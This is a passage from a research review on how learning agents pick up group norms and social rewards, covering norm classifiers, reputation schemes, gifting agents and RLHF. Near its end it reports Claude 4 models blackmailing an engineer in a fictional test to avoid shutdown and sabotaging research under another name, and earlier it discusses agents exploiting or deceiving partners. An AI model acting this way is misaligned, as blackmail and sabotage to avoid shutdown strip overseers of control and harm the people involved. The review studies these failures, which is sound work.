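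Continued reward also teaches an agent only what the people giving it approve of. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that their agent converges to the judgements represented in its environment, which may be wrong, and their model excludes agents that manipulate their judges. If the visitors to the room with the vase applauded whoever reached the door first, a socialised robot would learn to go through the vase. After 1,000 rounds of applause, a more careful teacher would need about 1,000 corrections to bring the robot back to even odds of avoiding it.

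## Can an agent learn the norms of a group?

A dozen people work in the potters' workshop, so a robot that joins it has no single teacher. Nobody has written down what they object to, and they mostly react to each other's behaviour. If the robot could learn from those reactions, it would know what the whole group enforces and not just what one person likes.

### Why norms are hard to learn

Some of any group's norms are arbitrary. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) uses the term "silly rules" for norms such as dress codes and greeting rituals, which groups enforce even though breaking them does no material harm. An agent that cares about harm can work out that it should not tread on drying tiles, but not that the potters expect everyone to greet the kiln.

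Sanctions also carry little information. People often punish with silence, coldness or exclusion, and online communities often remove a post without explanation. If a newcomer's message departs from local habits in ten ways and nobody replies, the newcomer cannot tell which one mattered. Groups have informal rules about how to punish, which *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls metanorms. These vary substantially between societies, so the same silence could be a rebuke in one group and ordinary politeness in another.

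Finally, as Hadfield pointed out, norms keep changing, sometimes within a single series of interactions.

### Learning from public punishment

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn norms by watching each other punish. In one of their games, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the group does best if it plants only one colour. Half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent has an incentive to leave the planting to others.

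Agents can hit each other with a short-range beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards deducts 10 points from its score and removes it for another 25 steps. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so the others can see what it has been doing.

Each agent trains a classifier that looks at an image of another agent and estimates the probability Ψ that the group would punish it. The training data come from every occasion on which any agent could have hit another. A hit counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. The agent then receives an extra reward whenever it uses the beam:

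- +b if Ψ is at least 0.5
- −2b if Ψ is below 0.5

This gives agents a motive to punish what the group punishes, and the risk of being hit gives them a motive to comply, even though nobody tells them which behaviour is wrong.

In 20 runs of the berry game, groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single colour and earned more in total, even after penalties. They also did better in 10 runs of a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The number of hits stayed about the same in the first game and rose in the second, so the improvement came from a change in what agents punished.

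The method amplifies whatever pattern of punishment first appears by chance. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If everyone eats equally and an ordinary berry is worth 1, berries are worth 1.5 on average in a red or green field but only 1 in a blue one. An agent in a blue group that plants red to raise this average risks punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that in some games the method might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. Treating restraint as approval adds another risk, because a group reluctant to punish would appear to approve of almost everything.

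The researchers stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps. When they let it keep learning in the pollution game, the group's reward rose quickly and then fell. This may have happened because agents stopped misbehaving, so the classifier received no new examples of misbehaviour and lost the ability to identify what to punish. Freezing the classifier prevents this, but it also prevents the classifier from learning later changes in the group's norms.

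Köster and colleagues showed in 2022 that enforcing a pointless rule can help artificial agents learn a useful one. They used a hand-written classifier instead of a learned one. A plausible explanation is that a pointless rule that people break every day gives a learner many chances to see how enforcement works, even if people rarely break the important rule. The drawback is that agents get punished for harmless acts.

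Milder reactions can also help. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, simulated a pandemic in which a norm barred infected agents from public places. Healthy agents could force an offender into quarantine, warn it, or hint at disapproval by behaving coldly. The offender treated a warning as half as strong as a real penalty, and a hint as 30% as strong. Norms took hold faster in societies that used hints, with fewer penalties and more satisfied agents, even though the researchers kept the amount of information equal. However, the hints were always honest, and the researchers gave every agent the ability to interpret them, so no agent faced the newcomer's difficult task of working out what a cold look means.

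### Learning from children's comics

An agent could also learn about norms before it meets the group. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* uses a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The classifier scores descriptions of actions as acceptable or unacceptable. It was up to 90% accurate on the comic, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text without further training.

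The researchers tested it in three small text-based games. In Clerk World, a post office worker earns reward for stamping forms and can also help customers and a colleague, but each act of help makes one form worthless. An ordinary agent learned not to help anyone.

Two of the remedies multiplied the task reward by a score from the classifier. These agents also rarely took helpful actions, which is unsurprising because helping earns no task reward to multiply. The third, policy shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. This agent behaved normatively two to six times as much, but earned only about 40% of the highest task score. Helping does not explain all of that loss, since the score fell later in training without a matching rise in helpful actions.

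The shaping rule itself may be partly to blame. It multiplies the agent's own score for each action, L, by the classifier's acceptable score minus its unacceptable score, N:

L′ = L × N

Suppose L is 2 for stamping and 1 for helping, so the agent helps 27% of the time. If N is 0.5 for stamping and 2 for helping, the new scores are 1 and 2, and the agent helps 73% of the time. Subtracting 3 from both original scores leaves the agent's initial probabilities unchanged, but the new scores become −0.5 and −4, and the agent helps only 3% of the time. The formula as printed can therefore make an action less likely because the classifier rates it highly.

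In another game, a superhero could stop a robbery by a short route that included beating an informant and shooting the robbers, or by a longer one that used favours and persuasion. The ordinary agent learned the violent route. The agents with multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful one, and the policy-shaping agent took it more than half the time.

However, the classifier's judgements were often strange. On average, it rated making fun of others (0.32 acceptable, 0.20 unacceptable) and shooting the robbers (0.32 against 0.29) as more acceptable than unacceptable, but walking south as more unacceptable (0.28 against 0.37). Its judgements also depended on wording. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, had described each action in three ways. With one set of descriptions, the classifier mislabelled some actions and the agent mixed peaceful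 and violent ones. The agent had learned to avoid actions whose descriptions sounded like Goofus, which is only loosely related to avoiding harm.

### Written rules and unwritten ones

Some norms are too important to depend on a classifier like this. *HAVA* (Varys, Sobey and colleagues, 2025) combines written rules that the agent can never break with social norms, learned from recorded behaviour, that it can break but is penalised for breaking. If the agent chooses a forbidden action, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead.

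The agent also has a reputation, w, between 0 and 1. After each action, it becomes

w ← min { w + α(e^w − 1) + 0.001, δ }

where δ measures how well the action fitted the norms, from 0 to 1, and α sets how quickly the system forgives. A serious violation reduces w to 0 at once, and good behaviour restores it slowly at first and then faster. The system multiplies positive rewards by w, so an agent with a bad reputation earns little from its task.

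Suppose that breaking the vase violates a learned norm. With α at 10, four good actions restore a ruined reputation. A robot that breaks the vase on its second move and goes straight to the door arrives with w at about 0.012, so its reward almost disappears. But it could also break the vase, step back and forth, and reach the door on its sixth move with its reputation restored. This earns 0.59, the same as the detour. With α at 5, the same strategy earns only about 0.16. Designers therefore have to make reputation recover slowly enough that the agent cannot simply break a norm and wait for its reputation to return.

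Varys and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to cross a junction quickly. The written rules covered the speed limit, right of way and collisions, and the learned norms covered how gently drivers speed up and slow down.

| Driver | Steps to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 | Speed up gently and give way, but sometimes exceed the limit |
| Written rules only | about 150 | Accelerates hard to avoid having to wait |
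| Learned norms only | about 160 | Speeds up gently, then crosses without giving way |
| HAVA | about 225 | Speeds up gently and gives way |

A statistical test could not distinguish HAVA's driving from that of the simulated humans, but this does not prove that they drove alike. The simulated humans were variations on the driving model that supplied most of the written rules, so the written rules and the humans' norms agreed unusually closely. They might conflict more often with real drivers. HAVA always gives priority to the written rule in a conflict, which is sensible only if the rule is right.

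### A newcomer among debaters

In these experiments, the agent either trained for millions of steps or was given a representation of the norms. Wynn and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn an unfamiliar norm from a few dozen interactions, as a person might.

In one experiment, the small model Gemma-3 4B joined a debating community as a newcomer alongside two established members running on GPT-5-nano. The agents answered 50 hard multiple-choice questions, revising each answer over three rounds after seeing each other's reasoning. The established members followed a hidden norm. If the newcomer's last message obeyed it, they shared their reasoning, which made the newcomer more accurate. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The newcomer mostly watched at first, then took part more and more.

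The researchers wrote 48 norms that a model could not infer from its training. Some required a symbol, a fixed phrase or a certain length. Others used invented words, such as "brimble" in place of "because".

A newcomer that could look back over its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norms, even when it ran on the much stronger Claude Sonnet, and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues then tried four normative modules, extra components that revise the newcomer's message before it goes out:

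- Direct Edit rewrites the message to match patterns in earlier conversations.
- Infer + Edit first writes a description of the norm and then applies it.
- Contrastive compares messages by established members with newcomer messages that they refused to answer.
- Theory of Mind also estimates what each member believes the norm to be.

All four helped, and Direct Edit did best, with an average of 61%. The results depended heavily on the kind of norm:

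| What the norm required | Average rate of following |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Adding an invented word, or starting or ending in a set way | about 45% |
| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Replacing a word with an invented one | 30% |
| Using a word exactly a certain number of times | 17% |

These figures reflect both how well a model finds the rule and how well it follows it. A model may identify the rule that a word must appear exactly twice and still use it the wrong number of times. Other differences are harder to explain. When the norm required messages to begin with a particular invented word, the model Qwen3 8B with Direct Edit complied 62% of the time for "gramblix" but only 1.6% of the time for "zorbax".

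Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that an agent needs a component dedicated to norms. However, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the instructions for three of the modules described a hidden rule, while those for the memory-only newcomer only told it to find constructive ways to restart a discussion. The newcomer may have failed partly because it did not realise there was a rule to look for.

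### Copying too much

In the next experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might require a smiley face, while one member wrote entirely in lower case. A newcomer that understood the community would copy only the smiley face.

The modules also copied the habits, which is over-imitation. Those that followed the norm more often also copied the habits more, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which compare the newcomer's messages with those of the members, copied somewhat less than the others.

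Some of this copying is reasonable. Direct Edit had instructions to match the patterns it saw, and adding an unnecessary star does no harm if it might be the key to the conversation. To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. A newcomer that copied these habits would have little room left for its answer.

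Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply. Both dropped by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the best model for running the modules. Wynn and colleagues infer that the models kept copying even though it made their performance worse. This is the most likely explanation, but long sonnets may also have made the real norm harder to spot.

Children do better than language models, at least in a different kind of task. They also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are norms, but Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers copied them selectively when copying meant a material loss. Nobody has given children and language models the same test, so the size of the gap is unknown.

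The available information was enough to separate norms from habits. The community cannot require a habit that only one of its two members has, since both take part freely. A newcomer could also experiment. If exactly one of the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish" is required, two messages are enough to find it. The first contains the bolt and the star. The second contains only the bolt if the members answered the first, and only "side" if they did not. None of the modules experiments in this way, although Wynn and colleagues suggest that future designs should determine whether a message would still have drawn a sanction without a given feature.

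Experiments like these are safe when the only penalty is a wasted message, but a robot cannot safely break a vase to find out whether people mind. In dangerous situations, it may be better off copying too much. An agent that became good at separating norms from habits would not necessarily be trustworthy, because, as Wynn and colleagues warn, the same skill could help it blend in deceptively and manipulate a group.

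### Norms that move

An agent that has learned a norm correctly can still enforce it after everyone else has abandoned it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* makes this objection to learning from children's stories, because even stories from ten years ago may reflect parenting norms that have gone out of fashion.

A description of what a group dislikes can also turn into a norm as people pass it on. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, people read that "Glerks do not like eating purple berries" because they find them icky, and described this to others, who passed it on in turn. Later readers were more likely to think that the berries were forbidden and that eating them deserved punishment. An agent that learned from the last description would enforce a ban that the first one did not contain.

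Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when everyone has an assistant that learns their values. The model represents three things as points in a space of possible values: what a person values (V), what the assistant believes they value (M), and what would serve them best in current conditions (E). Leaving out social influence and random variation, each step changes the first two as follows:

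V ← V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

M ← M + λ(V − M)

The person adapts to conditions at rate w, and the assistant updates its picture of the person at rate λ. The assistant also draws the person back towards that picture with strength α, because people are influenced by a system that keeps reflecting their own views. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person ends up behind them by a distance of

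(v / w)(1 + α/λ)

The table uses the paper's default settings (w = 0.05, λ = 0.1) with a steady drift of 0.002 per step. The third column follows from the same equations and shows how long the remaining error takes to halve after a sudden change, once the first adjustment is over. In the last column, the norms also move towards what people value, at the same rate as people adapt to the norms.

| Assistant's influence, α | Distance behind | Steps to halve the error | Speed of change in norms |
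|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 14 | 1/2 of the outside pressure |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 32 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 89 | 1/7 |

Tomašev and colleagues call the effect in the last column "double stagnation", in which assistants hold people back and people then hold back their institutions. The person may not notice, because the assistant seems to understand them perfectly while both fall behind. The distance between the person's values and the assistant's picture of those values is v/λ, or 0.02, however strong the assistant's influence.

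The paper treats delay as harmful because it defines E as the best values for current conditions. Real social change is not guaranteed to lead to better values, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that resisting it can be morally necessary. If a workshop were becoming careless with other people's pots, an assistant that slowed the change would do some good.

When a norm changes, an agent that keeps following the old version produces the delays in the table. Averaging across groups can be worse. In the model, if +1 is best for one community and −1 for another, strong social pressure moves both to 0, which suits neither. Following current practice and relearning quickly reduces the delay, since a higher λ shrinks α/λ. But a few people can easily mislead an agent that relearns quickly, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustments could make the system swing back and forth.

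Their own proposal is adaptive alignment, in which the assistant reduces its influence and learns faster whenever the person is far from E. In simulations, this helped people abandon outdated values after a sudden change. But the assistant has to know how far the person is from E, which requires it to already have a view of which values are best, and nobody can give it that distance outside a simulation.

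An agent can influence a group's norms even if it stays neutral. In the model, the assistant only reflects people's own values back to them, yet it slows change across a whole society. Hadfield suggested that an agent could follow human institutions without having a say in them. But once enough people rely on such agents, being slow to follow a new norm has much the same effect as supporting the old one.

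## Does rewarding agents for how they treat others make them behave well?

An agent can follow a group's norms to avoid punishment without caring how its actions affect anyone. Researchers have tried to make agents care by changing their rewards, and they call two different designs "social reward". In one, designers add a term that accounts for other agents to an agent's reward. In the other, the agents reward one another, so each agent decides which behaviour to encourage, usually for its own benefit.

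### A nudge towards cooperation

Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tried the first design in a game where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 more in that round, whatever the partner does.

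The agent was a Q-learner that remembered only the previous round. It received extra reward through potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The potentials came from Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, two Pavlov players who have just made the same choice can each expect 3 in every round from then on, for a discounted total of 30. If their choices differed, they both defect once before returning to cooperation, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28.

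The table shows what the learner receives if both players cooperated in the previous round, so that it starts from a potential of 30.

| Learner | Partner | Game reward | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3 | 0 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 4 | 0.9 × 28 − 30 = −4.8 | −0.8 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0.9 × 28 − 30 = −4.8 | −4.8 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −3 | −2 |

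When its partner cooperates, the learner now gets 0.8 less for defecting than for cooperating, whereas before it got 1 more, so it starts out inclined to cooperate. It still does better by defecting when its partner defects.

Babes and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each. Against an ordinary Q-learner, the shaped agent's median reward was 2.79 per round, almost the same as an unshaped Q-learner's 2.78. Shaping mainly improved the bad runs, raising the 25th percentile from 1.51 to 2.25. Tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that copies the partner's last move, did better than either, with a median of 2.93. The advantage of shaping disappears if the partner learns too slowly.

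When the partner always cooperated, the shaped agent learned to defect and earned 3.97 per round, leaving the partner with almost nothing. The shaping contains no term for the partner's reward, so it stops affecting the agent's behaviour once the agent has learned that defecting earns more. Babes and colleagues counted this as a success because they wanted an agent that could make the most of a fixed partner. It is still a safety failure, because the agent exploits anyone who always cooperates with it.

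### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made other agents' rewards a lasting part of each agent's own. They adapted a formula from economics:

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the agent's own reward, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents. The first penalty resembles envy and applies when others have more than the agent, while the second resembles guilt and applies when they have less.

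Suppose three agents receive rewards of 6, 2 and 2. With β at 0.05, guilt lowers the richest agent's utility only from 6 to 5.8. With α at 5, envy lowers each poorer agent's utility from 2 to −8. In the experiments, an agent could pay 1 to fine another agent 50. If a poorer agent fined the richest, its own reward would fall to 1, but its utility would rise to −1.5.

Since agents earn rewards at different times, their rewards were compared using running totals that gradually fade. This helps explain how such a small guilt weight can matter. If the totals fade by 5% per step and nobody else has earned anything, an apple worth 1 contributes 20 to the agent's totals when summed over time. With a guilt weight of 0.05, the guilt from that apple adds up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, as much as the apple was worth.

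Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games. In Cleanup, waste in a river stops apples from growing, and agents earn nothing directly for cleaning it. Groups of guilty agents solved this problem, with two members regularly cleaning the river. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, but never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. A single envious agent protected the apples by fining agents that took too many, though the group lost a great deal of reward to fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, and guilt helped only slightly in Harvest.

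Guilt worked only when enough of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because agents without guilt can eat the apples while the guilty ones clean. Envy protects against this, but it can also lead agents to harm others. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a better-supplied player's apples, although they gained nothing by it, while guilty agents gave away some of their own. Neither guilt nor envy penalises an agent for harming everyone equally, because both depend only on differences in reward.

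### Influence without benevolence

Comparing rewards requires agents to know what others earn. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding an agent k for changing what other agents do:

c_k = Σ D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s) ‖ p(a_j | s) ]

The sum runs over the other agents j. The first distribution gives the probabilities of j's next action after what k actually did, and the second averages those probabilities over everything k might have done instead. The further apart the two distributions are, the more k influenced j. Agent k's total reward is a weighted sum of c_k and its reward from the environment.

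Suppose a robot is equally likely to step left or right, and a person always goes up after a left step and down after a right step. Averaged over the robot's moves, the person goes each way half the time, so the robot receives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, for either step. The reward is the same whether the step shows the person the safe route or blocks one of two good routes.

The influence reward increased the total reward in Cleanup and Harvest. In one Cleanup run, the influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could infer from its movement that an apple was out of view. But Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways, and that the result may depend on the environment and on the balance between the two rewards.

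They think influencing others through messages is safer. In a second experiment, they rewarded agents for this kind of influence, while the listeners learned how to act from the environment's reward alone. A listener could ignore messages that did not help it, so a message had to be useful to be influential. Agents that were more influenced by messages also tended to earn more. However, this argument applies to messages on average, because a listener that has learned to trust a signal will also follow it on the rare occasion when it is false.

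### Caring about the next person

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, rewarded agents for leaving a place in a good state for whoever used it next. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

γ α₂ Σ P(V) V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function for the people who come next, and P(V) is its probability. V(s′) is the future reward they can expect from s′. The agent does not need to know exactly who will come or what they want. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much their future reward counts.

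If the next visitor to the room with the vase would lose 1 unit of reward were it broken, any caring coefficient above about 0.21 makes the detour the robot's best route. In the potters' workshop, where people want the rejected pot smashed, the same formula would reward smashing it.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. They compared an agent based on it with a purely self-interested agent and with one that considered future tasks but assumed it would do them itself. The table lists the extra steps for the agent and then for the next cook.

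| What the agent considers | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, task impossible | 0, 0 |
| Future tasks, as if it did them | 1, 0 | 1, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Others' future reward | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the self-interested agent left the fridge open and ruined the remaining food. In the peanut task, the next cook had an allergy, so only the agent that considered other people took the two steps needed to disinfect the kitchen. A tall agent that imagined doing the next task itself could put the salt on a shelf that was hard for a shorter cook to reach. In the cookie task, both agents that considered the future turned on the oven in advance, saving the next cook two steps.

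The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the caring coefficient, which sets how much weight it gives to others. In a crafting game, an agent with a small coefficient returned a shared key, helping the next agent while giving up almost nothing itself. When the coefficient was larger, it carried extra materials for the next agent, and the agents' average reward fell.

In another gridworld, each step gave a reward of −1, and a garden's owner lost 20 whenever someone walked through the garden. The agent walked through the garden when the coefficient on the owner's losses was 0 and went around it when the coefficient was 1. With a coefficient of 10, the agent gave up 50 in reward to build a fence, because it counted the next visitor's walk through the garden as a loss of 200. The fence forced that visitor to take a longer route.

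Designers also have to decide how to combine different people's interests. In a task where six agents wanted to play with the same doll, maximising the average result led the first agent to leave the doll near the majority. Maximising the result for the worst-off agent led the first agent to leave the doll where the longest distance between it and any agent was smallest. When the reward only penalised making others worse off, the first agent left the doll where it had found it.

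This approach assumes reasonable estimates of what others value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong estimates could make the agent harmful, and that people's rewards may be on different scales. A negative coefficient on others' rewards would make the agent harm people deliberately. An agent might also leave its task unfinished to avoid the penalty for its effects on others. In these experiments, the other agents followed fixed policies and acted only after the first agent had finished, so they could not learn to take advantage of it.

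### Who goes first at a crossing

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two players act simultaneously at a road crossing, one controlling a pedestrian and the other a car. Each player began with 50 points and lost some for changing speed. The first to cross earned 50 more, but after a collision the driver ended with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150.

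From 3,456 crossings by 96 people, the researchers identified three features of good coordination: it became clear early who would go first, one player yielded when the other pressed ahead, and the player with the advantage usually had priority. The researchers mostly put these principles into instructions for language models, but they used reinforcement learning in a supplementary experiment.

In that experiment, two agents started from the same imitation of human players and trained with PPO. One was rewarded for its own performance. The other also received

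0.01 ΔW/100 − 0.01 C_ent − 0.02 C_SVO

where ΔW is the change in the two players' combined expected score. C_ent penalises prolonged uncertainty about the outcome, and C_SVO penalises pairs in which both players push ahead or both hold back.

The average collision probability stabilised at about 0.05 with the social terms and 0.15 without them. In a tournament among ten policies, the agent with the social terms had the highest average score, both for itself and for the pair. The self-interested agent also scored fairly well, but mainly at its partners' expense.

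The researchers wrote the social terms by hand and set their weights through a grid search on human data. The search also doubled the weight on collision probability, from 0.015 to 0.030, so the social terms may not explain all of the improvement. The agent yielded to aggressive partners when necessary and still scored well, but these partners had frozen policies. A partner that kept training might learn that it could always push ahead.

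### Agents that reward each other

In the second design, the agents themselves supply the social reward. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) added an action that gives reward to another agent, which greatly improved learning in a game with a shared resource.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) applies gifting to a game where two agents can hunt together for a large reward or forage alone for a small one. An agent that hunts alone suffers a heavy penalty, so ordinary learners often settle for foraging. Gifts early in training reduce the risk and help the agents learn to hunt together. The paper argues that gifting, unlike reward shaping by a designer, does not assume that anyone can force the agents to be prosocial.

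An agent has difficulty learning to give rewards to another agent if it benefits only after the recipient has changed its behaviour. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room, in which one of two agents has to take a penalty of 1 for pulling a lever so that the other can get a reward of 10 at a door. An ordinary learner looks for the benefit of giving a reward within the same episode, but the recipient may need many episodes to learn to pull the lever.

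Their agent, LIO (Learning to Incentivize Others), has a separate function, with parameters η, that decides how much to give for each action. The recipient first updates its policy using the gifts. The giver then adjusts η to increase

J(η) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t] − α Σ γᵗ |gift_t|

The first term is the giver's own reward from the environment after the recipient has learned, and the second is a penalty for giving gifts. The formula does not include the recipient's welfare.

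Two LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9 in Escape Room, while ordinary learners ended with a negative total. In Cleanup, one agent cleaned the river while the other collected the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. But by 40,000 episodes, the second agent was also rewarding shots of the cleaning beam that missed the waste, probably because its usual partner no longer missed. A new partner could have collected this reward without cleaning anything.

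Two LIO agents also learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. But when an LIO agent played against an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating while defecting itself. Yang, Li and colleagues leave open how to prevent this kind of misuse.

Influencing a learner in this way also requires a lot of information about it. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) object in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that earlier methods rely on privileged access. One version of LIO estimates the partner's policy from its behaviour, but still requires the partner's observations and rewards.

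### Deception and exploitation

*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) argues that an agent able to shape another's reward can also deceive it. An agent that learns from rewards given by others has to trust their judgement, but they may have different goals. In Harvest, for example, an agent with unlimited reward to give could reward the others for exploring less and keep most of the apples for itself. The others would learn a policy that seemed to benefit them but left them worse off once the rewards stopped.

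This argument is plausible, but it does not demonstrate deception. Much of the evidence in the review consists of warnings about exploitation, made by the researchers who built these methods.

Chelărescu's master's thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), provides more direct evidence of exploitation. Chelărescu measures exploitation as how much more an agent would have earned by learning independently, without gifts. In a version of Escape Room where the door was worth only 1.1, independent learners stayed put and earned 0. Any payment between 1 and 1.1 for pulling the lever would have benefited both agents. With LIO, one agent learned to pull the lever and kept doing so after its partner stopped paying, so it lost 1 each time while the partner collected the reward.

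Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's ordinary agents soon stopped the behaviour they had been taught when the caregiver's rewards ended. This agent persisted after its partner stopped rewarding it, but that isn't necessarily a better result, because only the partner benefited.

Chelărescu then gave agents an action that rejected incoming rewards. This prevented the exploitation but also ended the cooperation, and both agents went back to earning about 0. In Cleanup, the giver lost out instead. The agent that collected apples and rewarded the cleaner ended with about −60, while the cleaner earned about 100. Independent learners earned about 5 each. When the apple collector tried to give less, the cleaner stopped cleaning.

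Refusing a bad deal helps an agent cooperate only if its partner responds by offering a better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that defects against tit-for-tat loses reward in the next round, and this was enough to make cooperation stable. In Harvest, the envious agents policed others less effectively when their envy was delayed. Guilt and a caring coefficient do not by themselves make an agent respond to mistreatment. This matters much more when agents share work or compete for the same resource than when a robot walks round a vase, where nobody gains by exploiting the detour. A partner that shares work or competes with other agents can learn to leave the burden to whichever agent cares most.

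## What do language models pick up from people and from other models?

Most of the agents described so far started out knowing nothing about how people behave. A language model has already learned from a large share of what people have written, so it brings social habits to any group it joins. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that its behaviour in the group depends on both those habits and the situation.

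A language model's habits are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they last until further training changes them. Information about its current situation comes from its context, the text it is processing, which affects only what it writes next. Clearing the context removes whatever the model picked up there but does not change the weights.

### From imitation to approval

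Pretraining is behavioural cloning on a large scale. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are all the people whose writing the developers collected. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the logarithmic loss that Foster and colleagues studied. This loss does not distinguish good conduct from bad, so to predict a comic strip about Goofus and Gallant, a model has to predict both Goofus's bad behaviour and Gallant's good behaviour.

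Developers then narrow the imitation with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of an assistant answering well. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses judgements instead of examples. People compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers from their choices, much as Brown and colleagues' method learned from ranked demonstrations. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first answer. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to the imitation-trained model it started from. The raters' approval is a social reward, but it reaches the language model through the reward model's learned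 copy of it, much like the internalised reward model that stood in for an absent caregiver.

This process can magnify a majority. Suppose nine out of ten raters prefer answer A to answer B, so the scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2, and suppose the model at first gives both answers equally often. If the penalty strength λ is 1, the best policy gives A 90% of the time, matching the raters. If λ is 0.5, the odds become 81 to 1, and the policy gives B only about 1% of the time, even though a tenth of the raters preferred it.

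### Where the comparison with upbringing breaks down

Language models learn from examples and approval, much as children do from their parents, but the resemblance is limited. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* that people learn norms by interacting, hearing reactions and adjusting to make a good impression, whereas language models train "in social isolation".

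A child also learns to speak among people who already react to what it does, while a language model absorbs the writing of millions of adults before anyone reacts to it. That reaction is usually a choice between two answers, with no reason given. Ferrarotti and colleagues reserve the term "interactive learning" for situations where everyone both gives and receives information, whereas in RLHF the rater judges and the model adapts. A child also has the social drives that Byrnes describes, while pretraining gives a model at most an imitation of them.

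Another difference is that people have written a great deal about how artificial intelligence behaves, much of it science fiction. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this explains why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of chat, but the test gave them tools with which to act. Kutasov and colleagues think the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and continued it as such stories usually go. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently taught the model to behave well as Claude, but less reliably when it played another character.

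### A society of a hundred chatbots

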